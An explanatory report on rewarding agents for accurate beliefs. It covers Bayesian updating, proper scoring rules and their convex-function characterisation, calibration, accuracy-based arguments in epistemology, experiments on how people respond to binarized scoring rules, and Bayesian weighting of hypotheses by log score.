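# Rewarding agents for accurate beliefs: proper scoring rules and rewards for hypotheses that fit the evidence

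## Beliefs, evidence and what a reward can act on

A reward for accurate beliefs is money or points given to an agent according to how well its stated probabilities or hypotheses agree with the facts or the evidence. The agent can be a weather forecaster, an expert advising a client, or a computer program in training. Believing or saying what the evidence supports does not always earn the agent a high reward. Whether it does depends largely on what the reward responds to. In this report, a higher score is always better, even for scores that some authors write as penalties.

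### Updating on evidence

Belief comes in degrees. A person can be 80% confident that it will rain and only 60% confident that the train will be on time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes two rules for these degrees that most Bayesians accept. The degrees assigned to a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is true, must be non-negative and sum to 1. When new evidence arrives, the person assigns zero to every possibility it rules out and multiplies the other degrees by the same factor so that the total is 1 again. This preserves the ratios between the remaining possibilities, so if one was twice as probable as another, it still is.

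Suppose an object is under one of four cups, each with probability 1/4. These starting probabilities are the prior. An agent lifts cups 1 and 3 and finds nothing, so their probabilities drop to zero and those of cups 2 and 4 rise to 1/2 each. These updated probabilities are the posterior. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains vision-language models (neural networks that take in images and text) on a game of this kind, and the program that runs the game computes the posterior before every move.

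Most evidence excludes nothing outright, and for that case one needs Bayes' rule in full. It uses the likelihood of each hypothesis, which is the probability of the evidence $E$ if that hypothesis $H_i$ is true. Multiply each prior by its likelihood, then divide by the total:

$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(H_i)\,P(E \mid H_i)}{\sum_j P(H_j)\,P(E \mid H_j)}$$

In a medical example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024), one person in a thousand has a disease, and a test comes up positive ten times as often for people who have it as for people who do not. A positive result raises the probability of disease from 0.1% to only about 1%, because healthy people outnumber the sick by 999 to 1 and the result multiplies the odds of disease by only ten.

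With reliable lifts, every likelihood in the cups game is 0 or 1. Suppose instead that each lift misses the object 10% of the time, independently of earlier lifts. Seeing cup 1 empty then has likelihood 0.1 if the object is there and 1 if it is elsewhere. The table gives the posterior for cups 1 to 4, in order, as the empty lifts accumulate.

| Empty lifts so far | Reliable lifts | Lifts that miss 10% of the time |
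|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| cup 1 | 0, 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.032, 0.323, 0.323, 0.323 |
| cups 1 and 3 | 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.045, 0.455, 0.045, 0.455 |
| cup 1 twice, cup 3 once | 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.005, 0.474, 0.047, 0.474 |

The support of a probability distribution is the set of hypotheses to which it gives more than zero probability. Reliable lifts shrink the support from four cups to three and then to two, but unreliable lifts that come up empty never remove a cup, because a positive number times 0.1 is still positive. (Seeing the object would remove the other three cups.) After ten empty lifts of cup 1 and none of the others, the probability of cup 1 is about one in thirty billion, yet the cup is still in the support. A small change in the reliability of the evidence thus makes the fact that a hypothesis is still possible almost useless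 for judging how probable it is.

The opposite mistake, giving the true hypothesis a probability of zero, is permanent, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the previous probability. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) relies on this property in its definitions. For example, an agent that wrongly takes its lifts to be reliable can rule out the right cup after one unlucky lift, and no later evidence will raise that cup's probability above zero.

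The prior also matters, though it affects the probabilities more than the support. Someone who knows that the object tends to go under cup 4 might start from 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6. After the same two reliable lifts, the probabilities are 1/4 for cup 2 and 3/4 for cup 4, but the support is still those two cups. Bayesians have long disagreed about which priors are acceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians want the probabilities spread evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason to do otherwise. A game designer can settle which prior to use by deciding how often the object goes under each cup, but doctors and scientists usually can't set the frequencies of what they study.

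### What a reward can change

After lifting two cups and finding them empty, the agent has a belief about the cups, can state something about them, and can choose to lift another. A reward can act on the belief, the statement or the choice, and these may not agree with each other.

The report is what the agent states. Neyman uses separate symbols for an expert's report and her true belief, because an expert who wants a high score may have reason to say something she does not think. In his example a forecaster believes that tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70%, cloudy with 20% and rainy with 10%. Her client promises to pay her the probability that she gave to whatever happens. To see what she will do, one computes her expected reward: the average of the possible rewards, each weighted by how probable she thinks it is. An honest report has an expected reward of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2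 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she claims to be certain of sun, she expects 0.7. The payment changes what she says and leaves her belief where it was. (Scoring rules under which the honest report is the only best one are strictly proper, and this one plainly isn't.)

With a language model, it is less clear what belief lies behind the report, and researchers have to infer it. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the confidence that 30 models state in words with measures of confidence computed from their output. On individual questions, the two correlate only weakly on average, though somewhat better on easier items and for stronger base models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result using a different method. It infers a latent belief from many of a model's responses to the same case, then tests how well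 a single stated probability can replace it. For the best models, the stated probability accounts for over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance, but for weak models it is a much worse summary.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. One study measures a model's confidence from its output on the question at hand, and the other from whatever best predicts its remaining answers. Both find closer agreement in stronger models. A strong model's stated probability therefore seems to be decent evidence of what guides its behaviour. It would be rash to assume the same of a weak model, or of any model once training rewards the stated probability itself.

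Choosing what to observe is also a separate matter. Before training, the models that Sin and colleagues test often write that several cups remain possible and then name one anyway. With a reward of 1 for the right cup and 0 for a wrong one, this is usually a poor choice. Naming a cup after the two empty lifts has an expected reward of 1/2. Lifting cup 4 first would show where the object is, because if cup 4 is empty, the object is under cup 2. The agent therefore does better to lift as long as the penalty for a lift is less than 1/2. If lifts are unreliable, the advantage is a little smaller, with one more lift raising the chance of a right answer from about 45% to about 86%.

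### What a reward can be computed from

Suppose the agent names cup 4 after the two reliable lifts. An outcome reward is 1 if the object is there and 0 if it is not, regardless of the evidence. An agent that named cup 4 before lifting anything would get the same reward if it happened to be right. A judge who knows where the object is can also score the agent's statements along the way. Sin and colleagues call this a process reward because it is given at every step, not only at the end, but it too depends on the hidden truth and can reward a lucky guess.

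A posterior reward depends on how probable the answer is given the evidence. Someone other than the agent works out the posterior and could give a reward of 1/2 for naming cup 4, wherever the object turns out to be. (A support-based reward is cruder, and treats cups 2 and 4 as equally good because both are still possible.) Over many games with the same evidence, the outcome reward for naming cup 4 also averages 1/2, provided the object goes under each cup equally often, so the two rewards have the same expectation. The posterior reward removes the luck in each game, which matters a great deal to an agent that has to learn from single games.

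This only works if someone has the posterior. Sin and colleagues have it because their simulators can enumerate every possible hidden answer and compute what each action would reveal. Outside a simulator, this is often infeasible. Neyman imagines a patient with results from five tests instead of one. If a false positive on the first test makes a false positive on the second more likely, a patient who treats the results as independent will update too far, and the data needed to correct for this may not be available. Even with a full model of the evidence, the exact calculation can be too large to carry out.

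A third kind of reward is computed from the agent's own beliefs, so it requires neither the truth nor an outside posterior. It might measure how far the agent's probabilities move or how much its uncertainty falls. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is 2 bits for four equally probable cups and 1 bit for two, so lifting the two empty cups would earn 1 bit in total. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* compares several such rewards. They are attractive when nobody knows the answer, but nothing outside the agent checks the update. An agent that misreads the first picture and becomes certain of the wrong cup earns 2 bits, the maximum possible in this game.

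### How training uses a reward

We can use expected reward to work out what an agent would do if it set out to maximise its reward, but a program trained by reinforcement learning does not necessarily set out to do that. The program acts and receives a number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program so that behaviour with higher numbers becomes more probable in similar situations. Sin and colleagues, for instance, sample several possible turns at the same point of a game and raise the probability of those that score above the average of the others. The adjustment covers the whole turn, including the line in which the model states its belief, although the main version of their reward is calculated without that line.

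Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this process need not produce an agent that wants reward. If a robot gets reward for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens whatever computations led it to do so, and those were probably about trash. He adds that selecting for something does not in general produce agents that pursue it. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, for example, but people mostly care about other things. Some algorithms provably converge on reward-maximising behaviour, but Turner replies that the proofs need conditions, such as wide enough exploration, that realistic agents do not meet. One early commenter objected that deep reinforcement learning does typically search for policies that get a lot of reward. This is compatible with Turner's narrower claim about what agents want. The behaviour of a reward-maximising agent is a good guide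 to what training favours, but only weak evidence of what the trained agent wants.

### Calibration and informativeness

A forecaster is calibrated if her stated probabilities match frequencies, so that it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) defines calibration slightly more generally, as the stated probabilities over a given set of events adding up to the number of those events that occur. Höltgen proves that if forecasts are calibrated on each group of outcomes that a user values equally, the total utility the user expects equals the total she gets.

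Calibration is also rather easy to achieve. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is calibrated, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) uses this example to show that calibration is only a minimal requirement. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) compares a weatherman who always says 50% with one who only says 0% or 100% and is always right. Both are calibrated, but only the second is useful. The first lacks refinement, also called sharpness, which is roughly how much information the forecasts carry.

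Two calibrated forecasters can differ in how useful they are, and we can measure the difference with the umbrella losses that Höltgen uses. Carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1 and going without one on a wet day is a loss of 3, so it is better to carry one whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. Suppose 30 of 100 days are wet. If one forecaster says 30% every day, her user always carries an umbrella and loses 70, 1 for each dry day. A second forecaster says 10% on 60 days, 6 of which are wet, and 60% on the other 40, 24 of which are wet. Her user leaves the umbrella at home on the 60 days and loses 18 on the 6 wet ones, then carries it on the 40 days and loses 16 on the dry ones, for a total of 34, less than half the first user's loss.

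In the cups game, an agent that ignores every lift and reports 1/4 for each cup throughout every game is perfectly calibrated, because over many games the object is under any given cup a quarter of the time. Yet it still gives 1/4 to a cup it has just seen to be empty. An agent that reports the exact posterior is also calibrated. If the reward depended only on calibration, both agents would receive it in full, so an agent would have no incentive to update.

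## A forecaster scored against what happens

Rewarding calibration is not enough to get a forecaster to report its actual belief. A client can instead score each forecast separately against the outcome and add up the scores. Whether this leads the forecaster to report its actual belief depends on the scoring formula.

### Why the obvious payment fails

The forecaster in the last section, whose client paid her the probability that she gave to whatever happened, did best to claim certainty. With only two outcomes it is easy to see why. If she believes that rain is 70% likely and reports a probability $p$ of rain, she expects

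$$0.7\,p + 0.3\,(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4\,p$$

An honest report of 0.7 has an expected payment of 0.58, while a report of 1 has one of 0.70. The expected payment is linear in $p$, so it is highest at 0 or 1. A forecaster will therefore claim to be certain of rain whether she thinks it 51% or 95% likely, and the client learns which outcome she favours but not how strongly.

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls this the linear score and finds the same fault in forecasts of continuous quantities. A forecaster whose belief about tomorrow's temperature is a bell curve expects a higher score from reporting a narrow band around the peak than from reporting the curve. In 1999 three meteorologists proposed a score for weather forecasts that adds up the probability a forecast puts on values close to the observed one, and it isn't proper either.

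### Two scores that favour honesty

The Brier score is $-(p-x)^2$, where $x$ is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecaster reports 0.7, she scores −0.09 on a wet day and −0.49 on a dry one, for an expected score of −0.21. A report of 1 scores 0 or −1, and she expects −0.30. To check every other report at once, call her belief $q$ and expand the expected score:

$$-q(1-p)^2 - (1-q)p^2 = -q(1-q) - (p-q)^2$$

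Her report has no effect on the first term. The second is zero when $p = q$ and negative otherwise, so only the honest report maximizes her expected score, which makes the Brier score strictly proper.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Its proof works for any number of outcomes and needs one fact about logarithms, that $\ln t \le t - 1$, with equality only at $t = 1$. Let $q_i$ be her belief in outcome $i$ and $p_i$ her report. Summing over the outcomes she thinks possible, the expected score of the report minus that of honesty is

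$$\sum_i q_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i} \;\le\; \sum_i q_i\left(\frac{p_i}{q_i} - 1\right) = \sum_i p_i - 1 \;\le\; 0$$

The difference is zero only if every $p_i$ equals $q_i$. Both proofs assume that the report does not change the chance of rain, which is safe to assume for the weather but not for every forecast.

Some scores are proper but not strictly proper, meaning that an honest report maximizes the expected score but some other reports do too. One example is the zero-one score, which is 1 if the outcome with the highest reported probability happens and 0 otherwise. The forecaster who believes 70% gets the same score whether she reports 51%, 70% or 99%. A reward of 1 for naming the right cup works the same way, since it can reveal only which cup the agent thinks is most likely.

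A strictly proper score remains strictly proper if the client multiplies it by a positive number or adds an amount that depends only on the outcome. The client can use these adjustments to make the payments positive. Other adjustments can make the score improper. Meteorologists often report skill scores, which measure a forecaster's improvement on a reference forecast as a fraction of the greatest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. On a single day with a reference forecast of 30%, the Brier skill score is 1 minus $(p-x)^2/(0.3-x)^2$. The denominator is 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it doesn't, so errors on dry days count more than five times as heavily. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% then does best to report 30%, which has an expected skill of 0, because reporting 70% has an expected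 skill of −0.76. The distortion fades when the skill score is an average over many independent forecasts.

### Every proper score comes from a convex curve

The Brier and log scores look unrelated, but one construction yields both, and every other proper score too. Take any convex function $G$ on the interval from 0 to 1, meaning a curve that never bends downwards. Draw the tangent to the curve at the reported probability $p$. The score is the height of that tangent at 1 if it rains and at 0 if it doesn't:

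$$S(p, x) = G(p) + G'(p)\,(x - p)$$

If a forecaster with belief $q$ reports $p$, her expected score is the average of the tangent's two heights, weighted by $q$ and $1-q$. Since the tangent is a straight line, this average is its height at $q$, which is $G(p) + G'(p)(q-p)$. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so her expected score is at most $G(q)$, which she gets by reporting $q$. If the curve has no straight stretches, every other report has a lower expected score, so the scoring rule is strictly proper.

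Conversely, every proper score comes from the tangents to a convex curve. For a fixed report, the expected score is a straight line in the belief $q$. Honest reporting gives the highest expected score at every $q$, so an honest forecaster's expected score follows the upper edge of these lines, which is convex. The line for each report touches that edge where $q$ equals the report, so it is a tangent there.

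For the Brier score, $G(p) = -p(1-p)$. For the log score, $G(p) = p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is minus the entropy. For the zero-one score, $G(p) = \max(p, 1-p)$, a V-shaped curve, and so many reports tie because its arms are straight. In each case $G(q)$ is the expected score of an honest forecaster with belief $q$. $G$ is higher near 0 and 1 than in the middle, so a forecaster who knows more can expect to score more.

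According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy published a general characterisation of proper scoring rules for finitely many outcomes in 1956, and others later extended it to continuous quantities. Savage's 1971 paper made the theory a foundation for subjective probability. Gneiting and Raftery gave a version for general outcome spaces, with a proof that takes a few lines. With more than two outcomes, the curve becomes a surface and the tangent line a plane, but the argument is the same.

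What a forecaster loses by misreporting is the gap at $q$ between the curve and the tangent drawn at $p$:

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = G(q) - G(p) - G'(p)\,(q-p)$$

This gap is called the Bregman divergence from $q$ to $p$. For the Brier score it is $(q-p)^2$, so a forecaster who believes 70% but reports 100% lowers their expected score by 0.09, from −0.21 to −0.30. For the log score it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one distribution is from another.

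Neyman points out that $D(q\,\|\,p)$ also measures how much a piece of information is worth to a forecaster who moves from $p$ to $q$ on learning it, judged by her new belief. The order of the arguments matters under the log score. Someone who believes 10% and reports 1% loses 0.144, while someone who believes 1% and reports 10% loses 0.071. Under the Brier score both lose 0.0081. Savage showed that for yes-or-no questions a symmetric loss of this kind must be a multiple of the squared difference.

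### Small probabilities

A forecaster who knows her belief and wants the highest expected score will report the same probabilities under any strictly proper score, but the choice of score matters when she has to decide which errors are worth the effort to avoid. A third well-known score, the spherical score, is the probability she gave to what happened, divided by the square root of the sum of the squares of all her reported probabilities. The table compares the expected loss under the three scores from three misreports about a yes-or-no event.

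| Belief | Report | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0100 | 0.0204 | 0.0137 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000098 | 0.0362 | 0.000050 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.000100 | infinite | 0.000051 |

The scores have different units, so their penalties are comparable only within a column. Under the Brier score, the penalty for calling a one-in-a-hundred event one in ten thousand is about a hundredth of the penalty for forecasting 40% for an event with a 50% chance. Under the spherical score, the ratio is even smaller. Under the log score, the first error has the larger penalty, and the penalty for calling the rare event impossible is infinite.

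Schervish's representation, which Gneiting and Raftery restate, explains the pattern. In it, many people use the same forecast, and each carries an umbrella if the reported chance of rain is above their own threshold $c$. A user caught in the rain without an umbrella loses $1-c$, and one who carries it on a dry day loses $c$. With $c = 1/4$, these are the umbrella losses of the last section, 3 and 1, divided by 4. Under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event equals minus the total loss of such a population, plus a constant for each outcome. Different scores correspond to different distributions of thresholds, and the weight at $c$ is the second derivative $G''(c)$.

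The Brier score has a weight of 2 everywhere, so the users are spread evenly and few of them care whether a probability is 0.01 or 0.0001. The log score has a weight of $1/(c(1-c))$, which grows without limit near 0 and 1. It therefore suits forecasts of rare disasters, where someone may need to act at a probability of one in a thousand. It is a poor fit for a client with a fixed budget, because the penalty can be infinite.

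With three or more outcomes, the scores also differ in whether they depend on the probabilities given to outcomes that didn't happen. Suppose the object is under cup 1 of four, and two agents both gave that cup 0.4, but one spread the remaining 0.6 evenly over the other three cups and the other put it all on cup 2. Their log scores are equal, but their Brier scores, summed over the four cups, are −0.48 and −0.72 respectively. The log score is essentially the only proper score that depends on just the probability of what happened. The statistician José Bernardo thought a scientist's conclusions should be judged on that probability alone. Atmospheric scientists have disagreed, because a forecast of 19 degrees on a day that reaches 20 is better than a forecast of 5. For such cases they use the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for every question of the form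 "will it be at most this warm?"

### Reporting after evidence arrives

So far the forecaster has had a fixed belief. Now let her see some evidence before she reports, and let her choose in advance what she will report after each thing she might see. If she plans to report $r(E)$ on seeing $E$, the expected score of the whole plan is

$$\sum_E P(E) \sum_H P(H \mid E)\, S(r(E), H)$$

The inner sum is the expected score of $r(E)$ for someone whose belief is the posterior given $E$. Under a strictly proper score, it is highest only when $r(E)$ is that posterior. She can choose each $r(E)$ separately, so her best plan is to report the posterior whatever she sees. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, prove a result of this form for conditionalisation, the philosophers' name for moving to the posterior. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) sets out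 an earlier argument by Brown that applies to choosing any act. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella also expects to do best by planning to act on the posterior.

The same reasoning shows that free evidence never lowers the expected score, a result usually credited to the statistician I. J. Good. The forecaster could ignore the evidence and report her prior, which has the same expected score as seeing nothing, so her best plan does at least as well. The expected improvement is the average of $D(\text{posterior} \,\|\, \text{prior})$ over the possible pieces of evidence, so it is positive whenever the score is strictly proper and some evidence would change her forecast. Under the log score, the expected improvement is the information gain, which is the expected fall in entropy.

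Take a disease with a prior of 0.1, and a test that comes up positive for 90% of people who have it and 20% of those who don't. Without the test, an honest forecaster expects a Brier score of −0.1 × 0.9 = −0.090. The test is positive with probability 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27, and the posterior is then 0.09/0.27 = 1/3. It is negative with probability 0.73, and the posterior is then 0.01/0.73, or about 0.014. Her expected score with the test is

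$$-\left(0.27 \times \tfrac13 \times \tfrac23 + 0.73 \times 0.0137 \times 0.9863\right) \approx -0.070$$

Most of what remains comes from positive results, because a belief of one third is still very uncertain. The expected log score also rises, from −0.325 to −0.225.

The guarantee applies only to the forecaster's expected score. If the patient has the disease and the test misses it, her actual score falls from −0.81 to −0.97. She also computes the expectation from her own beliefs about the test's reliability. If she wrongly believes that the false-positive rate is 2%, she will report 83% after a positive result and expect a score of about −0.025. With the real test she averages −0.137, which is worse than if she had never seen a result. Her scores over many patients would reveal the mistake, but the argument for conditionalisation would not, because she updates correctly given her assumptions.

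### Accuracy as the aim of belief

These proofs don't require the score to be money. Some philosophers use the score to measure how good a belief is, meaning how close it is to the truth. They then argue for the rules of probability as an economist would argue for a choice.

The first step concerns beliefs at a single time. Suppose someone is 70% confident of rain and 50% confident of no rain, so that her degrees of belief add up to 1.2. Her two Brier scores add up to −0.34 if it rains and −0.74 if it doesn't. With 60% and 40% she would get −0.32 and −0.72, which is better in either case, and she can know this before she sees the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011, revised 2023) gives the general theorem. Under any continuous, strictly proper measure of this kind, every set of degrees of belief that breaks the probability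 rules has a rival that obeys them and is more accurate however things turn out. No set that obeys the rules has a rival that is at least as accurate in every case and more accurate in some. James Joyce began this line of argument in 1998, and Richard Pettigrew has since developed it at length.

The usual argument for updating needs a stronger premise than the argument for coherence. *An Accuracy‐Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* contrasts the standard defence of coherence, which shows that incoherent beliefs are less accurate than some alternative whatever happens, with the standard defence of conditionalising, which shows that a person who fails to do so does worse only in expectation, before the evidence is in. Showing that adopting the posterior was the best plan also does not quite show that one should adopt it once the evidence arrives.

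Once $E$ is known, Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew compare possible new beliefs by their expected accuracy under the old belief, but count only the cases in which $E$ is true (a truncated expectation). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* shows that the posterior then scores best under any strictly proper measure. In *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023), Pettigrew returns to this argument after giving it up, and lists its premises: only accuracy has basic value for degrees of belief, every legitimate measure of accuracy is strictly proper, and one should maximise the truncated expectation. A sceptic can fairly object that the truncated sum already discards the excluded cases and keeps the old weights on the rest, which is most of what conditionalisation does.

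The premise about strictly proper measures has attracted the most argument, and the case for probability depends on it. Suppose inaccuracy is measured by the absolute difference between each degree of belief and the truth, instead of the squared error. If exactly one of three possibilities is true, someone who gives 1/3 to each is off by 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, whichever it is. Someone who gives zero to all three is always off by only 1, even though those beliefs are incoherent. The argument for probability then becomes an argument against it. So the choice of a strictly proper score needs a defence beyond the fact that it gives the right answer.

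In 2009, Joyce defended the requirement that a measure of accuracy be strictly proper. His first premise is that, for any set of probabilities, there is some body of evidence to which it is the only rational response. If the measure is not strictly proper, there is at least one set of probabilities whose holder would expect a different set to be at least as accurate. That person could rationally switch without learning anything, which contradicts the premise. Alan Hájek has criticised the argument and Pettigrew has defended it. Its weak point seems to be the first premise, which someone who doubts the probability rules need not accept.

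Ben Levinstein's defence is more practical. It values a belief by what it earns through the decisions it leads to, and it builds on Schervish's population of users. This seems the most convincing of the defences, because it explains why anyone should care about squared errors rather than absolute ones. It does so by giving up the idea that accuracy matters for its own sake. Levinstein has also objected that how much it matters to be right about something can depend on what is true, as when facts about a stranger become important only if one falls in love with her. If a score counts errors on wet days three times as heavily, a person who believes the chance of rain is 70% does best by reporting 87.5%, so such a score is not strictly proper.

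Graham Oddie objects that the usual measures of accuracy ignore how near a false belief is to the truth. In his example, the flag of Suriname has one star. One person is certain that it has two, and another is evenly split between two and three. Oddie thinks the first person is closer to the truth, but the Brier score gives her −2 and the second person −1.5, which is better. The continuous ranked probability score gives Oddie's ranking, with −1 for the first person and −1.25 for the second. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, measures that give his ranking in this case fail to respect nearness to the truth in others.

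A client who pays for forecasts can ignore most of this dispute. She can choose any strictly proper score because it encourages honest reports, without claiming that it measures how well beliefs serve their purpose. But she does have to consider whether real forecasters try to maximise their expected score.

### People facing a proper score

Most people would take a certain $50 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. When a forecaster is risk-averse in this way, a proper score no longer ensures an honest report. Suppose the client pays $8 × (1 − (p − x)²), and the forecaster values money by its square root, so each extra dollar means less to her than the last. If she believes the event is 80% likely, she does best to report about 74%. She then earns slightly less if the event happens but more if it doesn't. Honest reporting is her best strategy only if she is risk-neutral, meaning that she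 cares only about the expected number of dollars.

The binarized scoring rule, which Hossain and Okui published in 2013, avoids this problem by paying in chances of a fixed prize. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested a version in which a person who reports probability $p$ for an event wins $8 with probability $1-(1-p)^2$ if it happens and $1-p^2$ if it doesn't. These chances are Brier scores plus 1. Because the only possible payments are $8 and nothing, anyone who prefers more money to less wants the highest overall chance of winning, however much she dislikes risk. If she believes the event is 80% likely and reports 80%, she wins 96% of the time if it happens and 36% if it doesn't, for 84% overall. Reporting 70% would lower her overall chance to 83%, and reporting 50% would lower it to 75%.

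To test whether people report truthfully under this rule, an experimenter has to know what they believe, so Danz and colleagues told participants the correct probability before their first report. In each of ten rounds, undergraduates in Pittsburgh learned that a computer would choose a red urn over a blue one with a stated probability of 20, 30, 50, 70 or 80%, and reported how likely red was. They then saw two balls from the chosen urn, one at a time, and reported again after each. All participants read that accurate reporting would give them the best chance of the prize. The groups, of about 60 people each, differed only in what else they learned about the payoffs. The table gives the percentage of first reports that differed from the stated probability.

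| What participants learned about the payoffs | All rounds | Stated probability 50% | Other stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning for every possible report | 41.5 | 24.6 | 52.8 |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5 | 21.6 | 39.8 |
| A verbal description of the payment rule | 24.5 | 19.6 | 27.8 |
| No details | 21.7 | 23.7 | 20.3 |

Knowing the payoffs made people less truthful. Only 15% of participants who were given full payoff figures reported the stated probability in every round, against 50% of those given no details. The errors averaged about 17 percentage points. When the stated probability was not 50%, over half the false reports lay between it and 50%, which is what hedging would produce. Another group began with no details but saw after each round the chance of winning that their reports gave them. Their rate of false reports rose from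 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

Risk aversion does not explain this, since the rule removes its effect in theory and participants' measured attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. Danz and colleagues estimate that, when the correct answer was not 50%, about 38% of the false reports made with full figures would have occurred anyway because of the task itself. They attribute roughly 25% to difficulty in combining the two chances into one, because the calculator removed about that many, and the remaining 37% to some other feature of the incentives. Some participants said afterwards that they liked reporting 50% because it gives a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it is.

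Under the Brier score, a forecaster loses little by misreporting her belief slightly. The expected loss is the square of the error, so misstating her belief by 10 percentage points lowers her overall chance of winning by only one percentage point. If she is 99% sure an event will happen and reports 89%, her chance of winning rises from 2% to 21% if the event doesn't happen, and falls from 99.99% to 98.79% if it does. Because small errors are penalized so lightly, researchers who want a forecaster to put effort into her estimate have designed scores with steeper incentives.

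Danz and colleagues also tested the payoffs without asking for a forecast. They showed 162 people the list of paired chances that the rule offers, told them how likely each half of the pair was to count, and asked them to choose a pair. Most did not pick the pair with the highest overall chance of winning, and the wrong choices again leaned towards the middle. So people misread or dislike the payoffs themselves, even when no one asks them for a probability. The older method of paying the Brier score in money did no better. Under that method, too, false reports were more common when participants saw the figures (39.2%, against 25.6% without them), particularly for probabilities away from 50%.

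Participants in the group without details still knew something about the payoffs, because they had been told that accuracy paid. The right answer was also on the screen, so their truthfulness is evidence that they understood the question and trusted the experimenters, but not that the incentive worked. Reports made after participants saw the coloured balls are closer to ordinary forecasting, because participants had to work out the posterior themselves. Across all groups, only 6.9% of these reports matched the posterior exactly when it lay strictly between 0 and 1. When a ball settled which urn it was, 84.5% correctly reported 0 or 1. For posteriors of middling strength, people with full figures answered exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for people without details.

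Errors of this size can change a study's findings. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women, using the binarized rule to measure people's confidence that they would win. Among 74 participants who saw no payoff figures, men rated their chance of coming first about 15 percentage points higher than women who performed equally well, which agrees with the original study. Among 68 who saw the figures, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant, because the men's reports had moved towards the middle. The samples are small, but the change is in the direction we would expect from the urn experiments.

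Danz and colleagues suggest that researchers ask cruder questions with starker payoffs. For example, they could ask participants which outcome is most likely and pay them only if the outcome they named happens, which is the zero-one score. The answer contains far less information than a probability, but participants can't hedge it.

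## Hypotheses that gain influence by predicting well

The people in those experiments hedged or misread their payoffs. A fixed hypothesis, such as "this coin lands heads 80% of the time", can't do either, because it assigns heads the same probability whatever the reward. A learner can score its hypotheses as a client scores forecasters and reward high scores with more weight, meaning a larger share of influence over its next forecast. Bayes' rule is one way to do this.

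### Weight as accumulated log score

In Bayes' rule, each observation $x_t$ multiplies the weight of a hypothesis by the probability $p_i(x_t)$ that the hypothesis gave to it. Leaving out the rescaling that makes the weights sum to 1, the log of a weight after $n$ observations is

$$\ln w_i = \ln P(H_i) + \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p_i(x_t)$$

The sum on the right is the hypothesis's total log score. Since the log score is strictly proper, a hypothesis that gives the true chances is expected to gain on any rival that gives different ones.

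Suppose one hypothesis gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.5. The learner starts with equal weights and sees heads, heads, tails, heads. The first hypothesis gives this sequence a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.1024, for a total log score of −2.28. The second gives it 0.0625, for a score of −2.77. The posterior probability of the first hypothesis is 0.1024/(0.1024 + 0.0625), or 0.62.

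Now add "always heads" and start all three at one third.

| Tosses so far | Heads 0.8 | Heads 0.5 | Always heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| H | 0.348 | 0.217 | 0.435 |
| HH | 0.339 | 0.132 | 0.529 |
| HHT | 0.506 | 0.494 | 0 |
| HHTH | 0.621 | 0.379 | 0 |

"Always heads" leads until the tail comes up. Its log score then falls to minus infinity, and its weight drops to zero permanently. The other two hypotheses then have the same weights they would have had if it had never been included.

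The learner's own forecast is the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts. The product of the probabilities it gives the observed outcomes is the average of the hypotheses' likelihoods, weighted by their priors. That average is at least the prior of any one hypothesis times its likelihood. With $K$ hypotheses and equal priors, the learner's total log score is therefore at most $\ln K$ below the best hypothesis's, regardless of how much data there is or where it comes from. With only the first two coin hypotheses, the learner scores −2.50, which is 0.22 below the better one, and the limit is $\ln 2$, or 0.69.

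### Elimination and graded weights

A learner could do without weights by discarding each hypothesis as soon as an observation contradicts it and treating the rest equally. This works very well if every hypothesis makes definite predictions, the observations contain no errors and one hypothesis is exactly right. If the learner predicts whatever most of the surviving hypotheses predict, each mistake removes at least half of them. A learner that starts with 1,000 hypotheses can therefore make at most nine mistakes.

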